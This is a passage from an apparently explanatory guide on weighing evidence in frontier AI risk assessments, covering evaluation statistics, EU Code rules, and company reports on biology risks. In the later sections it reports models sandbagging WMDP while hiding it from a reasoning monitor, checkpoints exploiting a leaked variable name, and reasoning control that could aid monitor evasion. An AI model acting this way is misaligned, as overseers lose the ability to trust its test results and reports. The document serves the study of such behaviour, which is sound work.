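The answer depends so much on the starting estimate that the developer should write that estimate down before seeing any results, because afterwards it will be tempted to choose a convenient one.

### Results that can be wrong together

Multiplying in each new result works only if its error rates are conditional on the earlier results. In the worked case, the 80% has to be the evaluation's detection rate among dangerous models that the screen flagged. Their abilities are probably easier to detect than those of other dangerous models. The rate would probably be lower among dangerous models that the screen missed, since a model missed by one test is more likely to be missed by the next.

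Like a repeated screen, a second evaluation adds little if it shares prompts and tools with the first. Suppose the developer follows the first negative evaluation with another that uses new questions but the same prompts and software, and the result is again negative. If the two evaluations erred independently, both would miss only 4% of dangerous models, and the estimate would fall from 26% after the alarm to under 2%. But if three quarters of the misses happen because the prompts fail to bring out the ability, both evaluations would miss about 15% of dangerous models, and the estimate would fall only to about 6%, compared with 7% after the first evaluation alone.

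Alarms can overlap too. If two biology screens both reward textbook knowledge, a well-read but harmless model will set off both.

Evaluators can group results that share a model version, prompts, tools, questions or graders, and count each group as roughly one piece of evidence. For results in different groups, they should estimate how likely one test is to miss a dangerous model that another has missed. They will often have to guess, but guessing 50% is usually safer than unknowingly assuming that the tests are independent.

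Outside assessments can rely on some of the same evidence as internal ones. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) assessed the model's ability to do AI research, and called its assessment preliminary. It relied mainly on its knowledge of trends and earlier models and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. It also ran a few of its own tests over ten working days. In the system card, Anthropic described METR's findings as consistent with its own assessment. METR added an independent judgement of the evidence, but if weak elicitation had made the 212 scores too low, both assessments could have underestimated the model's ability.

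Written arguments have the same weakness. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe and pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about is "very unlikely" in the models covered. It supports this with four weaker claims, two with a rating of "unlikely" and two with only "somewhat unlikely". They are based on experience with earlier models and with deliberately adversarial training, on how Anthropic trained the current models, and on its alignment assessment. Several moderate reasons can add up to a strong one if they would fail for different causes. But Anthropic lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes, which would make the good test results of both the earlier and the current models less reassuring.

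### Safety margins in the decision

Suppose the threshold is a 50% success rate on a set of realistic planning tasks, and a model succeeds in 38 of 100 attempts. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 29% to 48%, which is below the threshold. But the developer expects new elicitation techniques to add up to eight percentage points before the next full assessment. Adding these to the upper end of the interval gives 56%, so the developer can't conclude that the model will stay below the threshold. If the model had succeeded in 30 attempts, the upper end would be about 40%, or 48% with the eight points added, and the model would pass.

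Results like the 38 successes are too close to the threshold to show whether the model has crossed it. The safest policy is to treat them as over the threshold, as Anthropic did with its inconclusive results for Claude Opus 4.

Ziosi and colleagues find that companies often apply their thresholds without safety margins. In METR's example framework, an imaginary developer uses numerical margins where it can calibrate them against the accuracy of past evaluations, and sets larger margins for more severe risks. Where it can't calibrate them, it relies on expert judgement, cautious milestones and more work on elicitation.

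A developer shouldn't count the same uncertainty twice when it sets a margin. In the worked case, the evaluation's 80% detection rate already allows for abilities that the evaluators failed to bring out. A developer that also added points to the score for this reason would apply safeguards more often than it intended. Techniques that nobody has invented yet need a separate allowance.

Developers also have to look at their thresholds together. If a model has a 7% chance of being over each of five thresholds, and the chances are independent, it has about a 30% chance of being over at least one. Under Measure 4.1 of the EU Code (Samwald et al.), signatories determine whether each risk is acceptable and whether the overall risk is acceptable.

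According to Ziosi and colleagues, a company in some other fields may accept one risk if it reduces risk elsewhere by at least as much. This makes little sense for catastrophic misuse, because a model that is poor at hacking is no less useful to someone who wants to make a pathogen.

### When results disagree or time runs out

If a screen raises no alarm but an intensive evaluation is positive, the developer should act on the evaluation. The developer should also fix the screen and recheck any other models it cleared.

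The opposite conflict, in which a screen raises an alarm but the evaluation is negative, will be more common because screens produce many false alarms. The developer can accept the negative result if the evaluation's elicitation was at least as strong as the screen's and the evaluators can explain the difference, for example by showing that the alarm came from textbook knowledge. If nobody can explain the alarm, the developer should assume a lower detection rate for the evaluation.

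When two intensive evaluations disagree, both may be right. A trial with novices and a panel of experts concern different actors, so one can show little danger while the other shows a lot. If both tests addressed the same question, the developer should act on the more worrying result until someone finds a mistake in it. Because people easily find faults in a test whose result they dislike, a reviewer who doesn't know the result should decide whether a fault is serious enough to discard the test.

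Early results from an unfinished evaluation can raise concern but shouldn't lower it, because a team that stops as soon as the results look good will tend to get good results. If the intensive evaluation in the worked case is still running on the day of the decision, the estimate stays at 26% unless the early results raise concern. In METR's example, if an outside evaluation doesn't happen because the developer can't find anyone qualified, the gap adds uncertainty.

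Missing answers can be miscounted in a summary without anyone noticing. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February argument that its models posed very little risk of a catastrophe through automated research. Part of the evidence was a survey of how people used the model, and Anthropic counted one missing response as a negative one in its summary. METR also criticised the survey's small sample and its wording. It still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated a key field. But it judged the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate and said it would probably have disagreed on that evidence alone. The conclusion may have been right, but someone using the same reasoning on a more capable model could easily reach a wrong one.

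A launch date can change what a developer releases, but it can't change the test results. Suppose the launch in the worked case is five days away and the repeat evaluation needs two weeks. The developer can wait, launch with the safeguards it would use for a model over the threshold, or give the model only to vetted customers. It can't launch as though the model were below the threshold. If it plans to publish the weights, waiting is the only sound choice, because safeguards and access limits won't last once the weights are public.

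The developer should choose this fallback before testing starts, when nobody yet knows which launch it will delay. Measure 4.2 of the Code supports such a fallback, since it lets signatories proceed only if they find the risks acceptable. Otherwise they have to withhold or restrict the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess it again. They also have to act if they can foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable, which would cover a model just below a threshold in the middle of a fast training run.

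### Numbers and expert judgement

The best argument for numerical estimates is that people can see what changed. In the worked case, one figure fell from 80% to 50%, and anyone can follow the effect on the conclusion or object to the new figure. The developer can also check how accurate its past estimates were. If it gives each of 20 models a 7% chance of being over a threshold, it should expect one or two to turn out to be over it.

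The main argument against them is that developers have measured very few of the inputs. A calculation based on guesses can produce a figure like 16.4% that looks much more certain than it is. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can compress uncertainty and give a false sense of precision.

Some evidence also does not fit into a formula. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined extensive private material on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Much of it had several plausible interpretations, and both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about what it showed overall. Nobody could assign a detection rate to such material, but experienced people can still ask which interpretation fits best and what they would expect to see if it were wrong.

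Expert judgement needs some structure, or the most senior or confident person will tend to decide. Each expert should first write down an estimate, a range and their reasons without seeing the others' answers. The group then discusses the reasons, and everyone revises their estimates privately. Ziosi and colleagues say that the proper use and limits of such methods for advanced AI haven't been studied enough, so a developer shouldn't treat agreement among its own specialists as proof.

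The two approaches work best together, with experts supplying the uncertain inputs and a calculation showing which of their disagreements matter. Suppose one expert thinks the intensive evaluation detects 30% of dangerous models and another thinks it detects 90%. In the worked case, the remaining chance that the model is dangerous would be 21% using the first estimate and 4% using the second. Averaging the detection rates would give 14% and hide the experts' disagreement about the decision. The developer should report the range and, if possible, run a test to find out which expert is closer.

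The chance of harm also differs from the chance that a model is over a threshold, because it depends on how many people would attempt an attack, how often they would succeed without the model and how well the safeguards work. Ziosi and colleagues describe a method that breaks representative attacks into steps, estimates each step without AI, and uses benchmarks and other indicators to judge how the AI model changes those estimates. Researchers have applied it to nine models of cyber risk. Assessors have much less experience to draw on in biology, so they will often be more honest if they give a range with a written explanation instead of a single figure.

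### What the EU Code requires in writing

The Code lets companies choose between these approaches. Under Measure 3.4, signatories estimate the probability and severity of harm and may express the estimate as a probability distribution, a score such as "moderate" or a grid that sets likelihood against impact. They then compare the result with limits they set themselves. For the main risks, these limits must include measurable capability levels, at least one of which the model hasn't reached.

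The Code requires a fuller explanation. Before putting a model on the market, a signatory prepares a report for the EU's AI Office. Measure 7.2 requires a detailed justification for accepting the risks, including the safety margins. The signatory also has to explain how it made the decision and whether outside evaluators influenced that decision.

The same measure requires the developer to describe the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. This description may be the most useful part, because staff can use it to decide what to watch for after the release. For example, the developer of the model with 30 successes could write that its conclusion would no longer hold if anyone found a technique that adds more than eight points to the score.

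Under Measure 7.3, the report must give all the evaluation results needed to understand the risks, and explain how the company ran and scored the tests and elicited the model's abilities. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and any transcripts that materially affected the assessment.

Random selection stops a company from choosing only flattering examples, and even a few transcripts can expose a common fault, such as a model refusing half the questions. Five transcripts will often miss rarer faults. If one transcript in ten contains a serious grading error, a sample of five has only a 41% chance of including one, though the AI Office can ask for more transcripts.

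### How Anthropic writes and approves its Risk Reports

A system card mainly describes one model, while a Risk Report is meant to give Anthropic's overall view of the danger from its models, given their safeguards. Under the current policy, Anthropic describes the threat models, the evidence about each model's capabilities and behaviour, and the safeguards in place. It then assesses the risk that remains for each threat model and overall, and explains whether the benefits justify it. The report can describe the situation as of a date up to 30 days before publication.

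In each report, the company also has to disclose where its practice differed from what it had described before. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the August report disclosed that filters meant to stop models from helping with biological weapons hadn't covered these chats for about eleven months, until April 2026. Anthropic revised an earlier verdict as a result. A capability test couldn't have revealed the problem, because the fault was in how the company had deployed its safeguards. A combined assessment therefore needs evidence that the safeguards are both switched on and effective.

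Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incident disclosures about how models had behaved in cyber evaluations. As with the filters, the evidence that changed the conclusion did not come from a planned measurement of that risk.

Anthropic's experts draft the report and collect criticism from colleagues and usually from trusted outsiders. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about the models. They then send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company. The board and the trust have to approve a report only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on a comparison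 with the risk from other companies' models.

This gives the final say to a chief executive who is also responsible for the company's commercial success. Anthropic shares the unredacted report with at least 200 employees, which offers some protection because many people could notice if the public version were misleading. But they see the final report, after the decision has been made.

Outside review usually comes late too. The policy requires it only if a report is too heavily redacted for readers to judge its conclusion and covers a model that Anthropic itself judges to have crossed the threshold for automating AI research. The trust can also request a review, but The Next Web reported that it hadn't done so. Reviewers receive the report within a week of when the board and the trust receive it, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. Anthropic says it will try to move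 the review ahead of the board's and may later require this. That would be a clear improvement, because reviewers could then affect the decision.

METR has reviewed several reports under varying terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had started to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. METR's later work drew on much more private information, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

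The August report came out on the 14th, and METR's two reviews followed on 20 October and 5 November. Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 in the meantime. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but calls it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Both can be true, because an early warning should come while the risk is still low. A developer should therefore record separately whether a model has crossed a threshold and how dangerous it is now.

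### A one-page evidence record

The template below covers one threshold, with the worked case as an example. The developer should fill in the first four rows before testing begins. The developer should also quote the threshold in full, because the wording can change. Anthropic's August report, for instance, lists updates to two thresholds since the previous report.

| Item | What to write | Example |
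|---|---|---|
| Decision | What the evidence is for, who decides and when | Public release; named executive; 1 March |
| Threshold and threat model | Exact wording, version, actor and steps | Meaningful help to a novice making a known pathogen |
| Starting estimate | Figure or range, with reasons | 10%, based on the previous model |
| Fallback | What happens if the tests are late or unclear | Release only with the stronger safeguards |
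| Model tested | Version, tools, refusals on or off, differences from the release version | Helpful-only version of the final checkpoint, with web access |
| Screen | Score, alarm level, refusal rate | 52, against an alarm level of 47; no refusals |
| Intensive evaluation | Result, uncertainty, elicitation, estimated error rates | Negative; detection rate cut from 80% to 50% |
| Open-ended red-teaming | Hours, areas explored, findings, tests they cast doubt on | 120 hours; reading papers first improves laboratory advice |
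| Shared weaknesses | Prompts, tools, questions or graders that several tests have in common | Screen and evaluation used the same prompts |
| Missing evidence | Unfinished, cancelled or failed tests | Repeat evaluation needs two weeks |
| Position | Above, below or too close to call, with the margin used | Too close to call; 16%, range 4–21% |
| Safeguards | What is in place, and evidence that it is running | Filters on for all users, including staff and contractors; logs checked on 27 February |
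| Disagreements | Who disagrees, why, and what would settle it | One expert puts the detection rate at 90%; repeat the evaluation |
| Conclusion | Decision, main reasons and present level of risk | Release with the stronger safeguards; remaining risk low |
| Conditions for reopening | Events that would make the conclusion invalid | A way around the filters, a new tool or a positive repeat evaluation |
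| Samples | Where to find at least five random transcripts per test, and any that changed the conclusion | Restricted folder, with the random seed recorded |
| Approval and review | Names, dates and outside comments | Approved 28 February; outside review due 30 March |

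## Checking a developer's published assessment

Outsiders rarely see a developer's internal evidence record. They have to piece it together from system cards, risk reports and policy documents. Six checks cover most of what matters:

1. Did the developer fix the alarm level before the test? The best evidence is the same figure in an earlier report. If a level first appears next to the score it applies to, readers have only the company's word that it came first.
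2. What followed each alarm? Every score above its alarm level should lead to a fuller test or to safeguards.
3. Which version of the model did evaluators test, and how did they elicit its abilities? Look for refusals, tools and computing budget.
4. How long did red-teamers have, and with what access? Their brief matters too, since a week of directed biology testing isn't open-ended red-teaming.
5. Which findings changed a test or a decision? If none did, the developer may have had no way of acting on them.
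6. What would overturn the conclusion? A useful answer names a result that could really occur.

Biology is a good area in which to try these out, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all report on it.

### OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* on 3 September 2026. The company has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, but the earlier card is useful because it explains why OpenAI was replacing some of its biology tests. OpenAI concluded that Astra was High for biology but not Critical. A model is Critical if it helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering cycle without human help.

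Four automated tests served as screens for the High threshold.

| Test | Questions | Alarm level | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, some with images | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors planted in published protocols | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

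OpenAI set the alarm levels from human experts' scores, so the levels don't depend on how well Astra did. It counts three of the four tests as above the alarm level, but on the unadjusted scores only two are, because the tacit knowledge test falls below it. Astra got 38 of that test's 60 questions right and refused or only partly answered another 16. Its score is 63% if those 16 count as wrong, 86% if they are left out and 90% if they count as right. OpenAI used the 90% figure, which is the most cautious, and printed the unadjusted score beside it, as every developer should.

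The one score below its alarm threshold, an adjusted 45.4%, offers limited reassurance. With 108 questions, sampling error could be as much as nine points either way, enough to bring the score up to the threshold.

After these alarms, OpenAI kept the High safeguards on. It reported no new laboratory trial of Astra, relied on earlier trials, and said that further trials might change its conclusion. Keeping the safeguards on is a reasonable answer to the second check, since they protect people whether or not the alarms are correct. OpenAI also thinks two of the four tests may be saturated and is considering retiring them.

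The screens for the Critical threshold ask the model to predict the results of real experiments.

| What the model has to predict | Alarm level | Astra's best score |
|---|---|---|
| How well altered shells of a gene-therapy virus package | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| How single changes to a human protein affect its function | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| How well bat coronaviruses enter cells through different mammals' receptors | 0.75 | 0.45 |
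| Which mutations will appear as a bacterial virus and a plasmid evolve together (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

The last three tests are new, and OpenAI set their alarm levels after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. It calls the levels preliminary and expects to revise them. It doesn't say when it set them, so readers can't confirm that it did so before anyone saw Astra's scores. Astra fell so far short of most of the levels that the timing probably made no difference. The exception is the first test, where a simple, freely available model scores 0.288 and Astra's score is 77% of the way from there to the alarm level. Both Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 0.529, would have set off an alarm at 0.5.

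The most instructive test, which OpenAI was retiring, gave the model five candidate proteins. Exactly one bound to the target, but the model wasn't told how many did. Astra scored 0.0%, against an old alarm level of 30%, and GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.6%. If a correct answer means naming the one true binder, a model that picked a candidate at random would score about 20%. A strong model that scores zero is probably failing for a reason other than ignorance of biology, such as naming several candidates or none.

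When OpenAI's staff read the transcripts, they found that some earlier checkpoints had worked out the number of binders from a variable whose name included "single_true". Someone who saw only the score would have found it reassuring. The finding contributed to the decision to drop the test, so the card passes the fifth check.

The third check finds a more serious problem in another part of the card. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch covert underperformance. The experiment shows that Astra can hide its ability when told to, but there is no evidence that it did so in the biology tests.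 Still, OpenAI's finding that Astra isn't Critical depends entirely on low scores, and the biology section doesn't discuss the possibility that Astra underperformed deliberately.

SecureBio, an outside nonprofit that studies biological risks and wrote the VCT, tested Astra. It had access to a helpful-only version and a pre-release checkpoint, with the production filters off. Scores on knowledge tests rose little or fell. Astra scored 65.9% on one about human pathogens, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored 66.5%, and 61.6% on another, where Sol scored 67.6%. But on six tasks that required agents to rebuild published biological AI models, the helpful-only version reached 83% of the published performance, up from 69%. It also produced the first answer SecureBio had seen get full marks on a test of evading DNA-order screening, though SecureBio's experts doubted that the answer was practical. As with Claude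 Mythos 5, knowledge tests alone would not have shown the improvement.

In its biology evidence, OpenAI lists red-teaming but doesn't give the hours spent, team size, brief or findings. Readers can't tell whether anyone looked for routes to harm outside the existing threat models, or how the red-teaming affected the conclusion.

### Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic's latest evidence is split between its August Risk Report and the system card for Mythos 5.1, which came out in September. The Next Web reports that the Risk Report covers the period up to 15 July.

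Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as over its threshold for known weapons but below the one for novel weapons.

*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), an independent assessment, agrees that the model is unlikely to be over the threshold for novel weapons but finds the evidence thin. Most of that evidence came from sessions in which experts and non-experts found the model's judgement and ideas weak. The sessions may have involved fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed the model's help with chemical weapons.

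A small panel can easily miss a problem. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic's signal for the higher threshold was a top rating from at least a third of the experts. If exactly a third of all qualified experts would give a model that rating, a panel of nine would still produce too few top ratings 38% of the time.

The review also questions the elicitation in an automated test of RNA sequence design. Human participants could spend two to three hours on the test. The model got two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and a million tokens, which would cost about $50 at the price of a related model. The review estimates that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources. Anthropic could resolve the question by showing how the model's score changes with a larger budget.

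The review's main concern is that Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of the model's chemical and biological capabilities, although it had given third parties a similar checkpoint to assess for other risks. Three months earlier, Anthropic had reported on Deloitte's panel for Mythos 5.

| | OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic: Claude Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Screens | Three of four above the alarm level for High; none of four for Critical | VCT 0.58, notable above 0.221; long virology tasks 0.81 and 0.87, notable above 0.80 |
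| Intensive evaluations | Laboratory trials of earlier models; SecureBio's agent tasks and expert review | Expert ratings; planning exercise with five biologists |
| Red-teaming | Mentioned, without hours, brief or findings | Expert and non-expert sessions directed at biology and chemistry |
| Outside testing | SecureBio, with a helpful-only version | None disclosed for this risk |
| What decided the higher threshold | Automated scores | Mostly human judgement |
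| Conclusion | High, not Critical | Able to help with known weapons; below the threshold for novel ones |

OpenAI based its most important conclusion on scores that anyone can compare with its alarm levels, but it is hard to know what a prediction about a bacterial virus shows about weapons. Anthropic relied instead on experts who judged something much closer to the real danger, but a different panel might have disagreed with them. No finding from open-ended red-teaming visibly affected the outcome of either company's biology assessment.

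### When the threshold itself changes

The first check applies to capability thresholds as well as alarm levels. Anthropic revised its threshold for novel weapons on 26 May 2026 to "better track the threat model of concern". Mythos 5 followed in June, so Anthropic was probably already testing it when it changed the wording. Anthropic then judged Mythos 5 to be below the threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards.

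In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the new wording covers only whether a model can substitute for scarce human expertise. He accepts this as a reasonable main scenario but worries about leaving out other routes.

The timing doesn't show that Anthropic changed the threshold to suit the model. Anthropic also made the change easy to find, since it publishes a marked-up copy of most revisions and its August report lists the new threshold near the beginning. Readers should compare the old and new wordings and ask whether the latest model would have passed under both. Ideally, developers would answer that question themselves whenever they change a threshold shortly before a release.

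An uncertain verdict on one model can also affect the verdicts on others. Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 5 by comparison with Mythos 5, concluded that Opus 5's chemical and biological risk was no higher, and gave it the same protections as Claude Opus 4.8. If the close call on Mythos 5 was wrong, the conclusion about Opus 5 may be wrong too. When a developer clears a model by comparison, a reader should therefore check the assessment of the reference model.

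### Google's Gemini 4 reports

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) appeared in October. Its chapter on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks assesses the model against Google's critical capability levels and against lower "tracked" levels, which the company introduced on 17 April in version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026) explains that a tracked level triggers assessment and mitigation once a risk is significant but before it becomes critical.

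The two levels help with the second check because readers can look for what Google did at the lower level. The same chapter has separate parts on threat models, further fixed tests, independent testing, and evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance. The last part addresses the gap in OpenAI's biology section. The part on independent testing is about a page long. Open-ended red-teaming has no part of its own, so readers have to look for it in the parts on threat models and independent testing.

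Readers also need to check that the report covers the right model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presented Google's approach to Argon's safety on 13 October. Fifteen days later, *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) introduced a newer model as the company's strongest. Argon's results apply to Carbon only if Google shows that Carbon is no more dangerous, which is hard to assume for a stronger model.

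### Ratings by SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute

A reader without time for a hundred-page report may turn to a published rating. In SaferAI's December 2025 ratings, Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' safety frameworks on 65 weighted criteria in four areas: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%.

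The ranking scores open-ended red-teaming separately, as one of three parts of risk identification, alongside classifying known risks and modelling how they lead to harm. No company scored more than 10% for committing to a process for finding unknown risks, so Anthropic could lead the ranking with almost nothing on this point. For readers interested in open-ended red-teaming, the separate score is therefore more useful than the total.

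| Area | Median | Best practice combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Some of the rated documents no longer apply. Anthropic rewrote its policy completely in February 2026 and has revised it several times since. One revision, in April, gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside review of Risk Reports. Google added its tracked levels the same month. These changes could raise the companies' scores for governance and risk analysis, but would probably not raise the score on unknown risks much, because tracked levels still concern dangers that Google has already named, and outside reviewers mostly examine the evidence a company gives them.

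Developers can fairly object that SaferAI rates what companies write rather than what they do. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this. They also concede that they scored whether a commitment exists rather than how good it is, that scoring involves judgement, and that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

Ratings of policy texts are still useful because the texts have begun to carry legal weight. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. They found phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" at important points in most frameworks. These phrases make a violation harder to prove, so the law may even encourage companies to use them.

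The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the tests companies reported for particular models. In the July edition, Anthropic had published more than ten chemical and biological evaluations of Claude Opus 4 in great detail, including red-teaming by Deloitte. Google DeepMind's account of Gemini 2.5 Pro was moderately detailed, and DeepSeek had published nothing for R1. The November edition also records what the tests covered and how evaluators ran them, including which tools the model had and which baselines they used.

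The comparison quickly shows whether a company published any tests and who outside the company took part. But it treats Deloitte's sessions, which were directed at a known danger, as one biology evaluation among others, so a long entry doesn't show that any of the work was open-ended. The models it covers are also more than a year old. The Institute's survey question about timing reveals more about external testing than a list of partners does, since one company had finished its outside tests only after deploying the model widely among its own staff.

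### What the STREAM standard covers

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a more detailed checklist for reports on chemical and biological benchmarks. McCaslin and colleagues developed it with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society, and included a three-page template for developers. Its criteria fall into six groups: relevance to a threat, how the test was built and graded, elicitation, the model's performance, baselines for comparison, and interpretation of the results.

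The last group overlaps most with the six checks. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to state what would prove their conclusion wrong and whether they registered this in advance. They also ask how much time staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether anyone notably disagreed. These questions reveal problems that a table of scores would not show.

Astra's biology section does well on much of this list. OpenAI gives the number of questions, explains who wrote them and describes the human baselines, such as 19 scientists with doctorates for the test on published protocols. It says less about elicitation, naming the tools for several tests but otherwise mentioning only "a variety of elicitation methods, including scaffolding and prompting where relevant". It doesn't say how long staff had to interpret the biology results, or what evidence beyond the screens would make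 it reclassify Astra as Critical.

STREAM covers how well a company reports a test, not how good the test is. A company could describe in full detail the protein test with the leaked variable name and still score highly, because the fault was visible only in the transcripts. A well-reported saturated test could also score highly.

The standard also leaves out red-teaming, and covers uplift trials only in an appendix of preliminary guidance. Readers most need detail on these parts of an assessment, because the results depend so much on who took part and what they were told. A similar standard for open-ended red-teaming could require developers to publish the number and background of the testers, how many hours they spent, what instructions and access they were given, how many findings they reported and what happened to each, since almost none of these details would help an attacker.

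### Why developers leave things out

Some omissions are justified, because even naming the step at which models are most useful might direct attackers to it. Anthropic's *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025) says the company redacted text either because it would have increased the risk of misuse or because it would have revealed commercial secrets without enough public benefit to justify it. Readers have more reason to doubt the second reason, because the company is weighing its own interests against the public's.

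As a compromise, McCaslin and colleagues propose that the developer leave sensitive details out of its public report but give them to an independent party, such as a government institute, whose statement then appears in the report. The arrangement works best if the statement is specific. "We reviewed the evaluation" is much less useful than a statement that the reviewers read the questions, checked a sample of the grading and found the score accurate.

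Time is the other constraint. McCaslin and colleagues observe that developers write these reports on tight commercial schedules, with many teams under pressure, which makes mistakes more likely. OpenAI corrected several of Astra's health scores 19 days after publication because it had misconfigured the evaluations. By the end of September it had also added appendices on two smaller models and a new line of agents to the card. Fully assessing each would have taken specialists away from the most capable model.

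This is a good reason to compare minor models with an assessed one and to write a shorter report on them, but a weak reason to leave basic facts out of a report on a company's strongest model. Evaluators know which checkpoint they used, when they set the alarm level and how many hours the red-teamers worked, and could write this down in an afternoon.

### What reviewers and regulators can see

Outside reviewers sometimes see almost all of a developer's assessment, including parts withheld from the public. For its pilot report, Anthropic gave METR all the redacted text and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which also drew on non-public material, found the support in the February 2026 report inadequate. Readers of only the public version might have suspected this, but they couldn't have known whether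 the missing support was in the redacted parts.

A similar check is possible for biology. The review of Mythos 5.1 cites SecureBio's report on a recent Risk Report as a model of what an outside assessor can do with non-public data and answers to follow-up questions. It recommends the same kind of outside assessment for major releases.

Regulators have powers that invited reviewers lack. The EU's AI Office receives a fuller report than the public does and can ask for more transcripts. A company also can't replace a regulator for being critical, as it can an invited reviewer. But the public learns little from the AI Office's copy unless the office acts on it or publishes its view.

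When a developer cites an outside review, readers should find out what the reviewers could see, how long they had, and whether the company could stop them from publishing. For example, when the AI Security Institute tested Astra, it could study the model's raw reasoning, which ordinary customers can't see. It found that Astra could follow instructions about the content of its reasoning in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This ability could help Astra evade monitoring. But the institute had limited time and could not finish testing Astra as an agent. In long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries that the public interface should have supplied were missing. The institute therefore made no claim about whether Astra would actually evade its monitors, and a company that cited these tests as a clean result would overstate the institute's findings.
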